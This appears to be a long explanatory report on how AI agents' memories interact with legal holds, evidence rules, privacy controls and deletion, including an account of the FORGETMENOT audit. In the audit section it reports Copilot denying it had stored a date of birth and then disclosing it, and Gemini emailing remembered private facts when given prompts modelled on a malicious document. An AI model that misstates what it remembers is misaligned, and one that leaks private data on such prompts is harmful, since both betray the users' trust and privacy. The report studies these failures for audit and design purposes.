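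| The agent deleted it on 1 April, but the company has an email confirming the change | None, because the email replaces it |
| The agent deleted it on 1 April, the principal never thought about it, and no other record exists | If the judge finds a lack of reasonable steps and harm to the company's case, the jury may hear about the loss |
| The principal remembered the note and let the schedule run in order to lose it | The judge may presume the note was unfavourable or dismiss the principal's case |

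The dates alone don't distinguish the last two rows, and in both cases the software followed its usual nightly routine. The committee counts routine, good-faith deletion in a person's favour, but not if the person uses the routine to get rid of evidence. It also asks judges to allow for individuals who know little about preservation duties.

The agent can prevent the problem on 20 March. "I'm going to sue" is a clear enough signal for it to suspend deletion of everything about the roof, including chats, notes, photos and payment records. It should then ask the principal to confirm the hold and discuss it with the lawyer. If it was a false alarm, the records will have been stored for a few extra weeks. The agent should keep deleting everything else on schedule. If the principal asks it to delete one of the held notes, it should warn that a court may treat this as destroying evidence. The warning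 has a drawback for the principal, who could no longer claim not to have known.

A fixed schedule also helps explain deletions that happened before the dispute. Ramsden and Loring (2026), in *Ephemerality and Managing Records in the Age of AI*, argue that not having a record is not in itself a failure. It becomes a problem when an organisation can't tell whether it left the record out on purpose, deleted it under a settled rule or lost it despite a duty to keep it.

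Rule 37(e) governs only federal civil cases. State courts have their own rules. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime that carries up to 20 years in prison.

### Preserving a record without using it

A hold requires that the record be kept, but the agent doesn't have to go on reading it. The roofing company may still have a standing permission to charge the principal's card, and the agent may have a note that the company is reliable. Both could matter as evidence, but neither should affect what the agent does in April.

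European law already lets a person ask an organisation to keep data that the organisation no longer needs but the person needs for a legal claim (GDPR, Article 18). The organisation may then store the data, but with few exceptions it can't do anything else with them unless the person agrees.

A designer can put the preserved copy in a separate, read-only store that the agent can't search. Once someone has checked that the copy is complete, the entry in working memory can expire on its normal date. This keeps the agent's answers current without changing the preserved evidence. Facts that are still useful, such as the lawyer's phone number, can stay in working memory.

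Thieves can still steal data from the separate store, and courts can still order its disclosure, just as they can with an archive of old conversations. The store should therefore hold only what the dispute requires.

### The ChatGPT preservation order

The largest test of these principles so far was a copyright case. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI in late 2023, alleging it had trained its models on the newspaper's work without permission. Other news organisations brought similar claims. ChatGPT's past answers were potential evidence, but OpenAI normally removed chats from its systems within 30 days after a user deleted them.

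In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona T. Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The court wanted to find out whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate share of the evidence of infringement, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025). The news organisations argued that people who used ChatGPT to get round a paywall might be more likely to delete the conversation. If so, the surviving chats alone would understate the infringement, and would understate it more as normal deletion continued.

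In *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), OpenAI called the newspaper's demand vastly overbroad and based on speculation, and argued that keeping everything broke its promises to users without helping to resolve the case. It asked the magistrate judge to reconsider and then appealed to the district judge. Meanwhile it complied, storing the data in a separate system that only a small, audited legal and security team could open.

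The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and most developers who used OpenAI's models in their own products. It didn't cover the Enterprise and Edu versions, or developers with a "zero data retention" agreement, because OpenAI had never stored those developers' data.

The news organisations couldn't test their theory once the chats were deleted, and they had no other way to get them. But testing it didn't require every deleted chat. If one in a thousand reproduced a news article, a random sample of 100,000 would measure that rate to within about 0.02 percentage points. The news organisations could reply that a sample shows how common infringement was but misses most of the individual examples. Even so, a sample would have been a more proportionate start than keeping the deleted conversations of nearly all ChatGPT's consumer users.

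The broad duty ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement between the parties that the judge approved on 9 October, and OpenAI could again delete most chats normally. It still had to preserve what it had already saved, except for conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving output from accounts that the news organisations had flagged, and the organisations could flag more, as Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* reported.

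On 22 October, OpenAI said it still held limited user data from April to September 2025. The range starts before the order, presumably because chats that users deleted in April had not yet reached the end of their 30-day deletion period in May. OpenAI said it would not hand the data to anyone "at this time". Engadget had reported that the saved logs would stay accessible in the case. Both can be true if the logs remain available for a future demand but OpenAI has not yet handed them over.

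The European exclusion came late, so a chat that someone in Berlin deleted in June 2025 could have stayed in storage until the agreement took effect. The GDPR's exception for legal obligations covers duties under EU or member state law, so a US court order doesn't qualify by itself. OpenAI could have relied on the exception for legal claims, but it would have had to show that keeping all those chats was necessary. When users asked about the GDPR, the company said only that it had to follow the law and that the demand didn't meet its privacy standards.

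In a separate dispute over disclosure, Wang ordered OpenAI in November 2025 to give the newspapers 20 million anonymised chat logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025). OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, but Wang found that it had not explained how users' privacy was at risk, given that a protective order already restricted the use of the data. Anonymising protects chats less than most other records, because people write their own names, employers and addresses into them. Users' privacy therefore depends largely on the protective order.

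A provider should build the ability to place narrow legal holds before a court asks for one. Ramsden and Loring advise organisations to test whether they can preserve the relevant AI data without preserving every interaction. If a provider's system can find chats by account, date and subject, its lawyers can propose an alternative to a blanket order. When the provider promises users deletion, it should also tell them that a legal hold could suspend it. OpenAI's deletion policy has an exception for data it must keep by law, but someone who presses "delete" is unlikely to have read it.

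### Chats as evidence, and the limits of privilege

Courts have started to see chat histories in many kinds of cases. The *Washington Post* found 12 such cases (Bradbury, 2026, *Your AI chats could be used in court*). The real number is probably higher, since many cases get no press coverage. In a set of California lawsuits, the families of people killed in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, allege that OpenAI was negligent. OpenAI asked the court to seal the shooter's ChatGPT logs, but a federal judge refused and permitted only narrow redactions (Lee, 2026, *Your ChatGPT Conversations Are Not Private*).

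People also ask agents for help with legal problems, and US judges disagree about whether an opponent can read those chats. Two protections might apply. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between clients and their lawyers to get or give legal advice. The work product doctrine covers material prepared for a lawsuit, such as notes on strategy.

In *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*, Judge Rakoff (2026) ruled that prosecutors could read reports Heppner had used Claude to write about how he might defend himself. Heppner, an executive whom prosecutors accuse of defrauding investors of more than $150 million, wrote the reports after he received a grand jury subpoena and later shared them with his lawyers. FBI agents found about 31 of these documents when they searched his home.

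Claude is not a lawyer, and that alone defeated the claim of attorney-client privilege. Rakoff added that the chats were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to train on them and disclose them to third parties, including in connection with litigation. Heppner could not make the reports privileged by sending them to his lawyers afterward. Rakoff also held that the reports were not work product, because Heppner had written them on his own initiative. If his lawyers had told him to use Claude, it might arguably have counted as their agent.

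A magistrate judge in Michigan reached a different result on work product in the same month. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, an employment case, a plaintiff without a lawyer used AI tools to prepare. The judge protected the material because AI programs are "tools, not persons", as Paul, Weiss' *Federal Courts Reach Different Outcomes* recounts. The judge reasoned that if uploading information to an AI platform gave up the protection, hardly any modern way of drafting a document would be safe. The ruling did not address attorney-client privilege, according to McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI's Evidentiary Issues* (2026).

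In *Morgan v. V2X*, another court agreed with *Warner*. The court said Heppner's case was different because people without a lawyer are their own advocates (EDRM, *Important A.I. Work Product and Protective Order Decision*, 2026). A Texas court has also protected a consultation with ChatGPT in a commercial dispute, according to Gil's article in the Israeli newspaper *Globes*, *התייעצתם עם AI לפני שפניתם לעו"ד. תצטרכו לחשוף את השיחה?* (2026).

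The rulings are partly compatible, because *Warner* and *Morgan* concerned people who represented themselves in civil cases, where the federal rule also protects documents that a party prepares without a lawyer's help. But they still conflict, because Rakoff rejected an earlier civil ruling on that point. Someone who has a lawyer but consults an agent without the lawyer's instructions has the weakest claim to protection.

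In *Morgan*, the court barred the parties from putting confidential material from the case into an AI platform unless the provider's contract forbids the provider to train on it or disclose it to others. The provider must also let users delete all of it on request, according to Mondaq's *AI on Trial*. An agent that saves facts without being asked could easily put its principal in breach of such an order, because a confidential detail might survive in a profile summary after the principal has deleted the chat.

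An agent should therefore not save facts from conversations about a legal dispute unless the principal asks. The duty to preserve applies to existing records and doesn't require anyone to create new ones. A saved line such as "thinks he may have misled the auditors" would give an opponent a convenient summary, without the doubts and context in the original conversation. The conversation itself must still be kept if it is relevant to the dispute. Privileged documents must be kept too, although the other side may never see them. Heppner's lawyers listed his reports as privileged, and prosecutors agreed not to read them until the judge had ruled.

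Keeping the memory at home would not have helped Heppner, because the agents found the documents in his home and did not need to ask Anthropic for them.

### Official records and personal files at work

An employee's agent may also fall under rules about what records the employer must keep. In January 2025, the US Securities and Exchange Commission announced $63.1 million in penalties against 12 financial firms whose staff had used unapproved messaging channels, leaving the firms without messages they had to preserve. The cases didn't involve AI, but Ramsden and Loring see a warning for AI in them, because a firm's duty to keep a record doesn't lapse when its staff adopt a new tool.

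US federal agencies received their own instructions on 21 August 2026. Fischer (2026) explains in *Memorandum to Federal Agency Records Officers* that these cover only the Federal Records Act, not privacy, security or the exchange of electronic evidence in lawsuits. Under the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, using an AI platform doesn't by itself create a federal record. To decide whether material is a record, an agency should consider whether staff used it for official business, relied on it for a decision, shared it or put it into the agency's systems, and whether the agency controls it or needs it for legal or business reasons.

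| Material | Likely a federal record if | Likely not a record if |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Staff save it in an agency system and share it or use it for official purposes | It serves only the employee's convenience |
| Answer from the AI | Staff save it in an agency system and use it for official business | Nobody acts on it |
| Meeting notes | Staff circulate them or treat them as the official account | They only help one person remember |
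| Log of AI use | The agency captures it and uses it, for example in an investigation | The agency takes no action on it, or it only refreshes the employee's memory |

The National Archives gives two examples. In one, an employee asks an AI platform some early questions for a white paper and keeps the log in case she needs it. She then changes topic and never uses or shares the answers, so they are probably not records. In the other, an agency logs everything its employees do on its AI platform. The security department suspects an employee of misusing resources, saves that person's log for a certain period and uses it to investigate. The log then becomes a record and belongs in the case file.

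Text that a service such as ChatGPT or Claude retains only on its own servers doesn't count as something the agency has "received". An agency could therefore have a lot of work-related material stored in a provider's memory, outside the agency's own records system.

Some of the materials that count as records are transitory or intermediary and have short retention periods. For the others, the retention rule depends mainly on the type of record, not on whether staff used AI. If an agent drafts an email, the rule for emails applies. The general federal schedules don't yet cover data that an agency keeps specifically to train AI, so an agency needs its own schedule for that data.

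This works well for the uses that the National Archives lists (research, summaries, first drafts, meeting transcripts and revision), because a person reads the output and decides what to do with it. It works less well for an agent that acts on its own memory. Suppose the agent saves a note that a supplier tends to overcharge for delivery. While the note only reminds an employee to check, it looks like a personal file. If the agent later rejects an invoice because of the note, the agency has arguably relied on it for a decision, even though nobody read it that day. The software should therefore log which memories contributed to each official action and copy them into the agency's files before they expire.

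However, "personal file" is a category only in records law. If the supplier sues over the rejected invoice, a legal hold can also cover the employee's private reminders.

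## Showing users what is kept and testing that view

A right to correct or delete memories is of little use to users who can't find them. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot each have a settings page that shows at least part of what they remember, and all four providers changed theirs between June and November 2026. The largest test so far ran just before most of those changes and found that agents could often recall much more than users could see.

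### What four agents let users see and change

| Agent | What the user sees | How to change it | What switching memory off does | How to get a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | A summary, or a list of saved facts in the older version | Type a correction, highlight a passage or delete an item | Leaves past chats in place | Export the chats; copy the summary by hand |
| Claude | A list of topics | Edit or delete a topic, or ask in a chat | Pausing keeps the memories; resetting deletes them all | Data export, which includes memory |
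| Gemini | A summary sorted into categories | Edit the text or describe the change | Leaves past chats in place | Copy the summary by hand |
| Copilot | A list of saved memories | Delete one or all | Leaves saved memories in place | Copy the list by hand |

ChatGPT's summary page dates from June, according to TechloMedia's *ChatGPT Gets Smarter Memory and a New Page* (2026). OpenAI describes the summary as a high-level view that may omit details, such as those that seem less relevant or come from sources ChatGPT doesn't display individually. The option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring up a subject but doesn't delete the source. If a user turns memory off and later back on, ChatGPT may create new memories from chats still in the history. With Anthropic's Claude, by contrast, conversations held while memory is paused stay out of memory even after the pause ends.

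Gemini's Memory summary is the newest of the four. It sorts details into categories such as relationships, work and interests, lets users edit or remove them, and shows a history of changes (Keverenge, *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary*, 2026). Google officially limits the page to adults in the US who pay for a Google AI plan, but Keverenge could open it on a free account outside the US. Gemini also adds details from connected apps to the summary (Ellis, *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you*, 2026).

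The summary works only if the user has also turned on the Keep activity setting. With that setting on, Google saves the user's chats and may use them to train its models, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. Users who want to check what Gemini remembers must therefore let Google keep more of their data.

According to Microsoft, turning off personalisation in the older Copilot app made Copilot forget its memories. In the app released on 18 August, saved memories stay until the user deletes them, so someone used to the old switch would be wrong about what it now does. Copilot may also use saved memories to personalise advertisements, unless the user turns that off.

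ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini also offer private chats that don't add to memory. Google still keeps Gemini's temporary chats for 72 hours, and saving a temporary chat in ChatGPT turns it into a regular one.

### A list, a summary or a notice

Suppose the agent has saved the instruction to book nothing before 10:00. A list shows it as one line. A summary might mention a preference for later meetings in a paragraph about work. A notice at the moment of use would appear under a reply that proposes an 11:00 appointment and link to the saved instruction.

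Lists are the easiest to check. They can grow long, but the 80 ChatGPT users studied by Dash and colleagues averaged only about 26 saved facts each, which take a few minutes to read. Some people also rely on the exact wording. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, one user describes using saved memories as "a lightweight configuration layer" and finds the change to a summary really disruptive. A few forum posts can't show how many people feel this way, but the complaint makes sense, because a summary can turn a rule such as "nothing before 10:00" into a mere liking for late starts.

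A summary is quicker to read, and it can cover patterns the system draws from old chats but never saves as separate facts. However, users can't see what it omits. Someone who reads three accurate paragraphs about their job can't tell that a fourth, about their health, is missing.

Notices that show which memories the agent used for a reply can help the user catch a bad one right away. ChatGPT may list sources below a reply, such as a past chat, a saved memory or an email from a connected account, and the user can mark a source as not relevant. Claude links to the past conversations it has used and lets the user delete them. But OpenAI warns that its sources may not include every factor that shaped a reply. A notice also can't reveal a memory that the agent hasn't used yet, and it comes too late if the agent has already emailed the memory to someone else.

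These three designs work best together. The list should be the complete record, and each sentence of a summary should link to the entries it is based on. Ordinary replies need only a small notice that the principal can open. Before the agent sends a message or spends money, it should show the remembered facts it is about to use, while the principal can still stop it.

### What people expect the agent to remember

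Many people have no reason to open a memory page because they don't think it contains anything. *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) found that a substantial group of participants thought memory lasted only for a single chat. One said it "exists in the same dialogue, but not across dialogues". Other common views were that memory was an extension of the model's training data or an active way of processing information, and many participants admitted that they didn't understand it.

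These ideas affect what people do. Participants who thought memory ended with the chat would start a new chat to "reset" a model that was stuck on a flawed instruction. This clears the current conversation, but the instruction will come back in the new chat if the agent has saved it. Someone with the same idea might describe an illness in one chat and expect it not to carry over to the next. Some participants may have been right about the products they used, since memory was less common then.

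*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) cites similar findings and says that companies often present memory as storing what the user explicitly tells it to save. But when Dash and colleagues examined facts in ChatGPT's memory, they found that it had saved nearly all of them without being asked. A settings page can't correct this misunderstanding by itself, but a short message when the agent saves its first fact would reach people who would never look at their settings. Microsoft's workplace version of Copilot asks whether to save information that seems important, and it shows a "Memory updated" notice when the user tells it to remember something.

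### How the FORGETMENOT audit worked

*FORGETMENOT*, published in November 2026, compared what users could see with what their agents could recall. The researchers began with nine agents and finished with five: ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika, a companion app. Meta AI and Perplexity dropped their memory features during the study, Grok's bot detection blocked the tests, and Mistral's free plan allowed only about 25 messages a day.

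The researchers invented two people and gave each about 83 attributes in 11 categories, including health, finances, family and life events. They chose rare but plausible values, such as an uncommon illness in a young adult, so that a correct answer would probably come from memory rather than a guess.

A program then used the free accounts through their ordinary websites. It held about 13 conversations of 10 to 14 turns for each persona, who mentioned the attributes while asking for help with everyday tasks. Some messages contained typing errors, as real ones do. In the first version, the persona never asked the agent to remember anything. In the second, the persona pasted in text that happened to contain phrases such as "remember".

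The researchers tested the accounts in three states: with everything in place, with the chat history deleted but persistent memory kept, and with both deleted. In each state, they asked directly what the agent remembered, first in general and then about each attribute by name. They also tried to draw out the same facts indirectly, through tasks, pressure or invented situations, and copied the memory page where there was one. With three repetitions, the audit took about 3,800 sessions, 6 million tokens and 400 hours.

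GPT-4.1 checked whether each answer contained the right value. It was correct on 99% of the 500 answers that two people had also labelled.

### What the agents stored and what users could see

The table covers the ordinary conversations, after the researchers deleted the chats but kept persistent memory. Each figure is the share of the 83 attributes that appeared at least once. The figures for specific questions, and Replika's total, were calculated from the gaps and averages in the paper.

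| Agent | On the memory page | In answer to a general question | In answer to specific questions | By any of these methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 39.8% | 31.3% | 71.1% | 80.7% |
| Replika | 38.6% | 42.2% | 48.2% | 59.0% |
| Copilot | 0% | 18.1% | 34.9% | 39.8% |
| Gemini | 0% | 16.9% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| Claude | 25.3% | 6.0% | 25.3% | 31.3% |

ChatGPT stored the most, including 91% of the health attributes, yet OpenAI has told users that it trains ChatGPT not to remember health details unless they ask. That promise may apply only to saved memories, not to what ChatGPT works out from past chats, but a user who reads it is unlikely to draw that distinction. Claude stored the least, but it stored every financial attribute, such as income and net worth.

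On average, specific questions revealed 21 percentage points more than the memory page. The gap was 31 points for ChatGPT, 10 for Replika and zero for Claude, the three agents with a page. Gemini and Copilot showed no stored attributes on any page at the time, so their gap was everything they recalled. Claude's page was still incomplete, because the page and specific questions each revealed 21 attributes, while all the methods together found 26.

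The agents' own overviews of what they remembered were too incomplete to replace a page that lists it. When asked a general question about what it knew, Claude covered 5 attributes, a quarter of what its page showed. Microsoft told users of the older Copilot app to check their changes by asking "What do you know about me?", but in the audit, that kind of question revealed about half of what Copilot disclosed when asked about each attribute by name.

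An agent can also deny having a fact and then use it. Copilot denied storing a persona's date of birth when asked directly, but disclosed it when prompted indirectly. Across the agents, tasks drew out health facts 14% of the time, compared with 10% for direct questions.

### What came back after deletion

The next table shows how often an agent gave the right value when asked about an attribute by name. The chats had already been deleted in every case, so the comparison isolates the effect of also deleting the persistent memory. The last column averages the results for direct and indirect questions after full deletion.

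| Agent | Ordinary chats: memory kept | Ordinary chats: memory deleted | Pasted text: memory kept | Pasted text: memory deleted | Average after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35.0% | 26.7% | 45.5% | 28.3% | 17.8% |
| Replika | about 26% | 13.4% | about 21% | 17.8% | 15.4% |
| Copilot | 24.8% | 23.8% | 33.3% | 1.9% | 10.4% |
| Gemini | 10.3% | 0.0% | 21.4% | 7.9% | 3.7% |
| Claude | 10.1% | 0.6% | 19.4% | 5.0% | 2.1% |

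These percentages are lower than the storage rates because they are based on the agent's answers, and an agent that recalls a fact in one answer may not mention it in the next.

Deleting Copilot's memory made almost no difference after ordinary chats, but it removed nearly everything after chats with pasted text. The deletion after ordinary chats may not have finished when the test began, or it may never have taken effect. A user who presses the button can't tell whether the deletion worked.

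The researchers also tested whether stored facts could escape by email. Only Gemini would send messages without further help, so they tested it alone, with all its memory in place. In 31.9% of the tests, the email that arrived contained the fact being tested, although the current conversation hadn't mentioned it. Across all the tests, Gemini's emails disclosed 59 of the 83 attributes at least once, including a home address, a mother's maiden name and an immigration status. Identifiers such as passport numbers had a lower disclosure rate of 10%. The prompts were meant to trigger disclosure, as a malicious document might, so the results are a poor guide to how often Gemini's ordinary emails contain something private. But users would have found no warning of the risk in Gemini's settings.

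### How much weight the results can bear

Two personas are a small sample, and their attributes are not fully independent. Each conversation covered roughly one category, so an agent that ignored one conversation would lose seven or eight attributes at once. The figures may also be unstable. Replika stored 59% of the attributes from ordinary chats but only 47% from text with phrases like "remember", which should have made it store more, although it refused some of the pasted text, which may explain part of the drop. Differences of a few points between agents, such as Claude's 31.3% and Gemini's 33.7%, are probably not meaningful.

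The automated judge is reliable enough for the large figures but not for the smallest. If it mislabels one answer in a hundred, those errors alone could account for Claude's 0.6%. The claim that all five agents leaked after deletion therefore depends on the pasted-text results, where Claude and Gemini reached 5.0% and 7.9%.

Guessing is harder to rule out. A surname or card number is hard to guess because its value is rare, but the attributes also include gender, marital status, country and language, which a model could guess from very little information. Testing an account that had never received the facts would show how often this happens, but the paper describes no such control. The judge labeled confident wrong answers separately, and their rate would also have revealed guessing, but the paper doesn't report it. But after deletion, ChatGPT still mentioned a persona's ulcerative colitis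 and the approval of an H-1B work visa, which would be very hard to guess. Gemini would also probably have scored above zero if the direct questions had been easy to guess.

The researchers waited 48 hours after deleting everything, but OpenAI and Anthropic allow themselves up to 30 days to clear deleted data from their systems. When a user turns off ChatGPT's access to past chats, OpenAI sets the same limit for clearing what ChatGPT remembered from them. So the audit can't show that any provider kept data longer than it promised.

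But a user who deletes a memory expects the agent to stop using it at once, even if a copy stays on a server for a month. OpenAI encourages that expectation by stating that deleting a saved memory prevents its use in future personalisation. By that standard, waiting two days before testing was more than enough. A second test after five weeks would have shown whether deletion was slow or had failed.

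ChatGPT's high rate may have another cause. The researchers deleted its chats and its list of saved memories, but OpenAI's current instructions for removing a fact also cover the memory summary, which OpenAI introduced in the month the audit began. If the test accounts already had the summary, some facts could have survived there. The result would then partly reflect an incomplete deletion procedure, but if two privacy researchers and a supervisor missed a step, ordinary users will probably miss it too.

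All the tests took place in June and July 2026, before Copilot gained its new list, Claude switched to topics and Gemini added its summary, so the gap may be smaller now. The strongest finding is that ChatGPT and Replika could still state specific, private facts two days after what looked like a full deletion by the user. The ranking of the agents is much less certain.

### A small audit with harmless facts

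Anyone can run a smaller version of this test without exposing real information. It takes about six weeks, mostly waiting, and requires three accounts with the same plan and settings.

1. Write the test facts. Each pairs a harmless subject with a random value, such as a bicycle nicknamed Quillorn or a houseplant called Admiral Tebb. Draw the values from a long list so that a guess has almost no chance of being right. Avoid facts like the colour of a shed.
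2. In the first two accounts, mention each fact in its own conversation while asking for help with something ordinary. Never tell the third account.
3. After two days, copy the memory page of both accounts. Then ask what the agent remembers, ask about each fact by name, and set small tasks that would need it. Facts that surface in the answers but not on the page are the gap.
4. In the first account, delete everything by following the provider's current instructions, and take a screenshot of each step. Leave the second account alone.
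5. Ask again in all three accounts after two days, and once more after the longest deletion period the provider gives.
6. Count an answer only if it contains the exact value. Have someone who doesn't know which account an answer came from check the unclear ones.

The second account shows whether the agent still answers such questions when it has the facts, and the third measures guessing. Without the second account, a model change that made the agent answer less often would look like successful deletion.

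Asking about a deleted fact can spoil later tests, because if the agent repeats the fact, it is then stored in a new chat. ChatGPT's temporary chats avoid this, since they can use existing memories without creating new ones. For other agents, the tester can divide the facts into two groups and ask about each group only once, on different dates after deletion.

If a tester checks 60 deleted facts and none resurfaces, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the true rate of resurfacing is below about 5%. If each fact had a 5% chance of resurfacing, independently of the others, the chance that none of the 60 resurfaced would be only 4.6% ($0.95^{60}$). The same result with 20 facts gives a limit of about 14%, and with 300 it gives about 1%. If one fact out of 60 resurfaces, the limit rises to about 7.7%.

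Only facts that the agent recalled before the deletion count towards the 60, because a fact it never stored can't test whether deletion works. At the storage rates in *FORGETMENOT*, a tester would have to plant about 75 facts in ChatGPT and about 190 in Claude. A tester who divides the facts into two groups needs twice as many.

The weakest assumption is that the facts come back independently of each other. All the facts in one account depend on the same deletion, and if it fails, most of them may come back together. The 5% limit therefore applies only to other facts in that account after that deletion. To learn how reliable the delete button is, the tester has to repeat the test in several accounts on different days.

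Harmless facts may also behave differently from private ones. After the ordinary chats in *FORGETMENOT*, life events came back 20% of the time and locations 17.5%, while identifiers came back far less often. A company that audits its own agent should therefore include invented sensitive facts in its tests. Even if the agent can't or won't repeat a fact, the provider may still have it.

### What a good view shows

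A good view takes its contents directly from storage, not from the model's answer to a question. For each entry, it shows at least where the memory came from, its date, whether the agent inferred it, when the agent last used it, and when it will expire. Two entries might look like this:

| | An instruction | A guess |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Book nothing before 10:00 | Likes Nirvana |
| Source | Chat of 3 November 2026 | Chat of 20 November 2026 |
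| Stated or inferred | Stated | Inferred from a request for similar bands |
| Last used | 2 December 2026, to propose a dentist's appointment at 11:00 | Never |
| Next date | Review on 1 February 2027 | Delete on 20 December 2026 |

Each entry's source lets the principal check the agent's reading against their own words, and marking inferences shows them which entries to check first. For someone with little time, the most helpful field is when each entry was last used, because sorting by it shows which entries are affecting answers now. It also shows which entries the agent has never needed, and these are good candidates for deletion. If the agent has shared a fact with someone else, the view should name the recipient, because deleting the entry won't retract what was sent.

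Current products have some of these fields. ChatGPT's older list can include a version history on some plans, and Gemini's summary has a history of changes. Products are further from offering expiry dates. Microsoft keeps saved memories in the workplace Copilot until the user deletes them, and Google does the same with the instructions that users give Gemini. Outside auditors have even less information. Anthropic doesn't log members' edits to their memories on Claude's business plans, so the log can't show when an entry changed or its earlier wording.

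*FORGETMENOT* recommends that regulators make providers disclose everything about a user that can influence an agent's later behaviour. That is a good test of whether the view is complete, because it would cover facts drawn from past chats and connected accounts, which a list of saved facts leaves out. Where the view can't show an item separately, it should at least list the source, for example "412 past chats, searchable".

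A complete view is also a risk, because anyone who picks up an unlocked phone can read it. The researchers suggest a password or PIN for the most sensitive categories. The principal could then lock a diagnosis while leaving a coffee order visible.

### Correcting a memory

When a user objects to an entry, it may be false, or it may be true but unwelcome, as when an agent keeps mentioning a dog that has died. The user may also want the entry deleted. ChatGPT has separate controls for these cases, but users could easily mistake "Don't mention this again" for deletion. A label such as "Keep, but don't bring up" would be clearer.

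Corrections work best on single entries. In Claude, an edit to one topic applies to every later conversation. Microsoft's instructions for the current Copilot app cover deleting memories but not editing them, so the surest way to fix one is probably to delete it and tell Copilot the right version. In any of these products, the mistake remains in the original chat, and an agent that searches old chats may find it again. The system should attach the correction to that chat too, so that a search returns the mistake and the correction together.

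A correction can leave a trace of what it removed. Ellis asked Gemini to remember two cats and later typed an instruction to remove them from the summary. Gemini could no longer answer how many cats there were, but it still remembered a change to the summary regarding cats. That trace was harmless here, but it would have revealed most of the secret if the subject had been a divorce or a pregnancy.

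What the history of changes shows should therefore depend on how sensitive the entry is. If a meeting time changes, keeping the old value helps explain why the agent once booked a call at nine. If the principal deletes a sensitive fact, the history should show only that they deleted an entry and when, not what it was about. The agent shouldn't be able to read that record.

### Moving memory to another provider

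Users still mostly move memory between providers by copying and pasting. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* supplies a prompt that asks the old agent to list everything it has stored about the user, in the user's own words and with dates where available. The user pastes the answer into Claude, which extracts the key information and saves it as separate entries. Anthropic calls the feature experimental and warns that Claude may not keep personal details unrelated to work.

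Google introduced a similar tool in March 2026 (*Make the switch*, 2026). Gemini can also import whole chat histories in files of up to 5 gigabytes, according to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*. In April the tool wasn't available in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK, although people there have a legal right to a copy of their data. Google may train its models on the imported chats, so someone who had kept their old chats out of training could undo that choice by moving them.

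This method's main weakness is that the old agent writes the list. In *FORGETMENOT*, a similar general question revealed fewer than half of the attributes that ChatGPT could recall. Anthropic's prompt is more thorough, since it names the kinds of information to include and asks the agent to confirm that nothing remains, but that confirmation comes from the same model that wrote the list. A principal should compare the list with the memory page, and with a full data export if the provider offers one.

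Pasted text also loses most of its provenance. An entry such as "Likes Nirvana" looks like something the principal said, whether or not they did. Unless the new agent keeps the original date, the retention period for a job title from 2024 starts over. Any false entries that an outsider planted are copied too. The new agent should mark everything it imports as unconfirmed, keep the original dates, and ask the principal about permissions and spending limits before acting on them.

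A file with one record per entry, each with the same fields as a good view, would solve most of this. It would also be an unusually complete dossier on one person, so the principal should delete the file once the import has worked. The old provider will keep its own copy until the principal deletes that too.

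## Deleting a memory and everything derived from it

A user who has moved to a new provider, or who regrets telling an agent something, will want the old memory deleted. A delete button usually removes the entry the user can see, but it often leaves the chat the entry came from, the agent's replies that used it, and copies in search indexes and backups.

### Four meanings of "forget"

Suppose the agent has a note about the principal's knee operation, and the principal types "forget about my knee". They might only be tired of hearing about it. They might want the agent to stop taking the knee into account, for example by no longer limiting hotel searches to ground-floor rooms. They might want the fact deleted from the agent's memory, or they might want the provider to have no copy of it anywhere.

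| What the principal means | What has to change | Closest control today |
|---|---|---|
| Don't mention it | What the agent writes | "Don't mention this again" in ChatGPT |
| Don't use it | What the system puts in the prompt | Pausing Claude's memory, which stops the use of everything in it |
| Remove it from memory | Saved facts, summaries and any chats the agent can search | Deleting the entry and every chat that mentions it |
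| Erase it everywhere | Logs, backups and reviewers' copies as well | No single button; the provider's own deletion process, over weeks or months |

If an agent stops mentioning the user's knee but keeps choosing ground-floor rooms, it is still using the memory. OpenAI nevertheless uses one heading in its instructions for requests to stop mentioning a memory and requests to stop using it.

Research systems also blur these meanings. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* distinguishes forgetting, which makes a memory less detailed or harder to retrieve, from deletion, which changes what remains stored, active or recoverable. One of its examples of deletion is Kumiho, which keeps every old version for auditing and hides outdated ones from ordinary searches. Most principals would call that "don't use it". Ding and colleagues likewise describe much of what is called forgetting as "a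 retrieval edit, not an erasure".

### What the delete buttons do, and how long they take

The table shows what happens when a user deletes a chat, according to the providers' own pages.

| Product | What stays | Stated delay |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Saved memories made from the chat | Gone from view at once, and from OpenAI's systems within 30 days |
| Claude | Memories made from the chat | Gone from the history at once, and from back-end storage within 30 days |
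| Gemini | Public links to the chat; copies that human reviewers have seen, for up to three years | Gone from view at once, from storage in about two months, and from backups within six |
| Copilot at work | Saved memories | Inferred details go within seven days, once the user has deleted every chat that contained the information |

The consumer version of Copilot also has separate controls for chats and saved memories, so Microsoft leaves the user to delete both.

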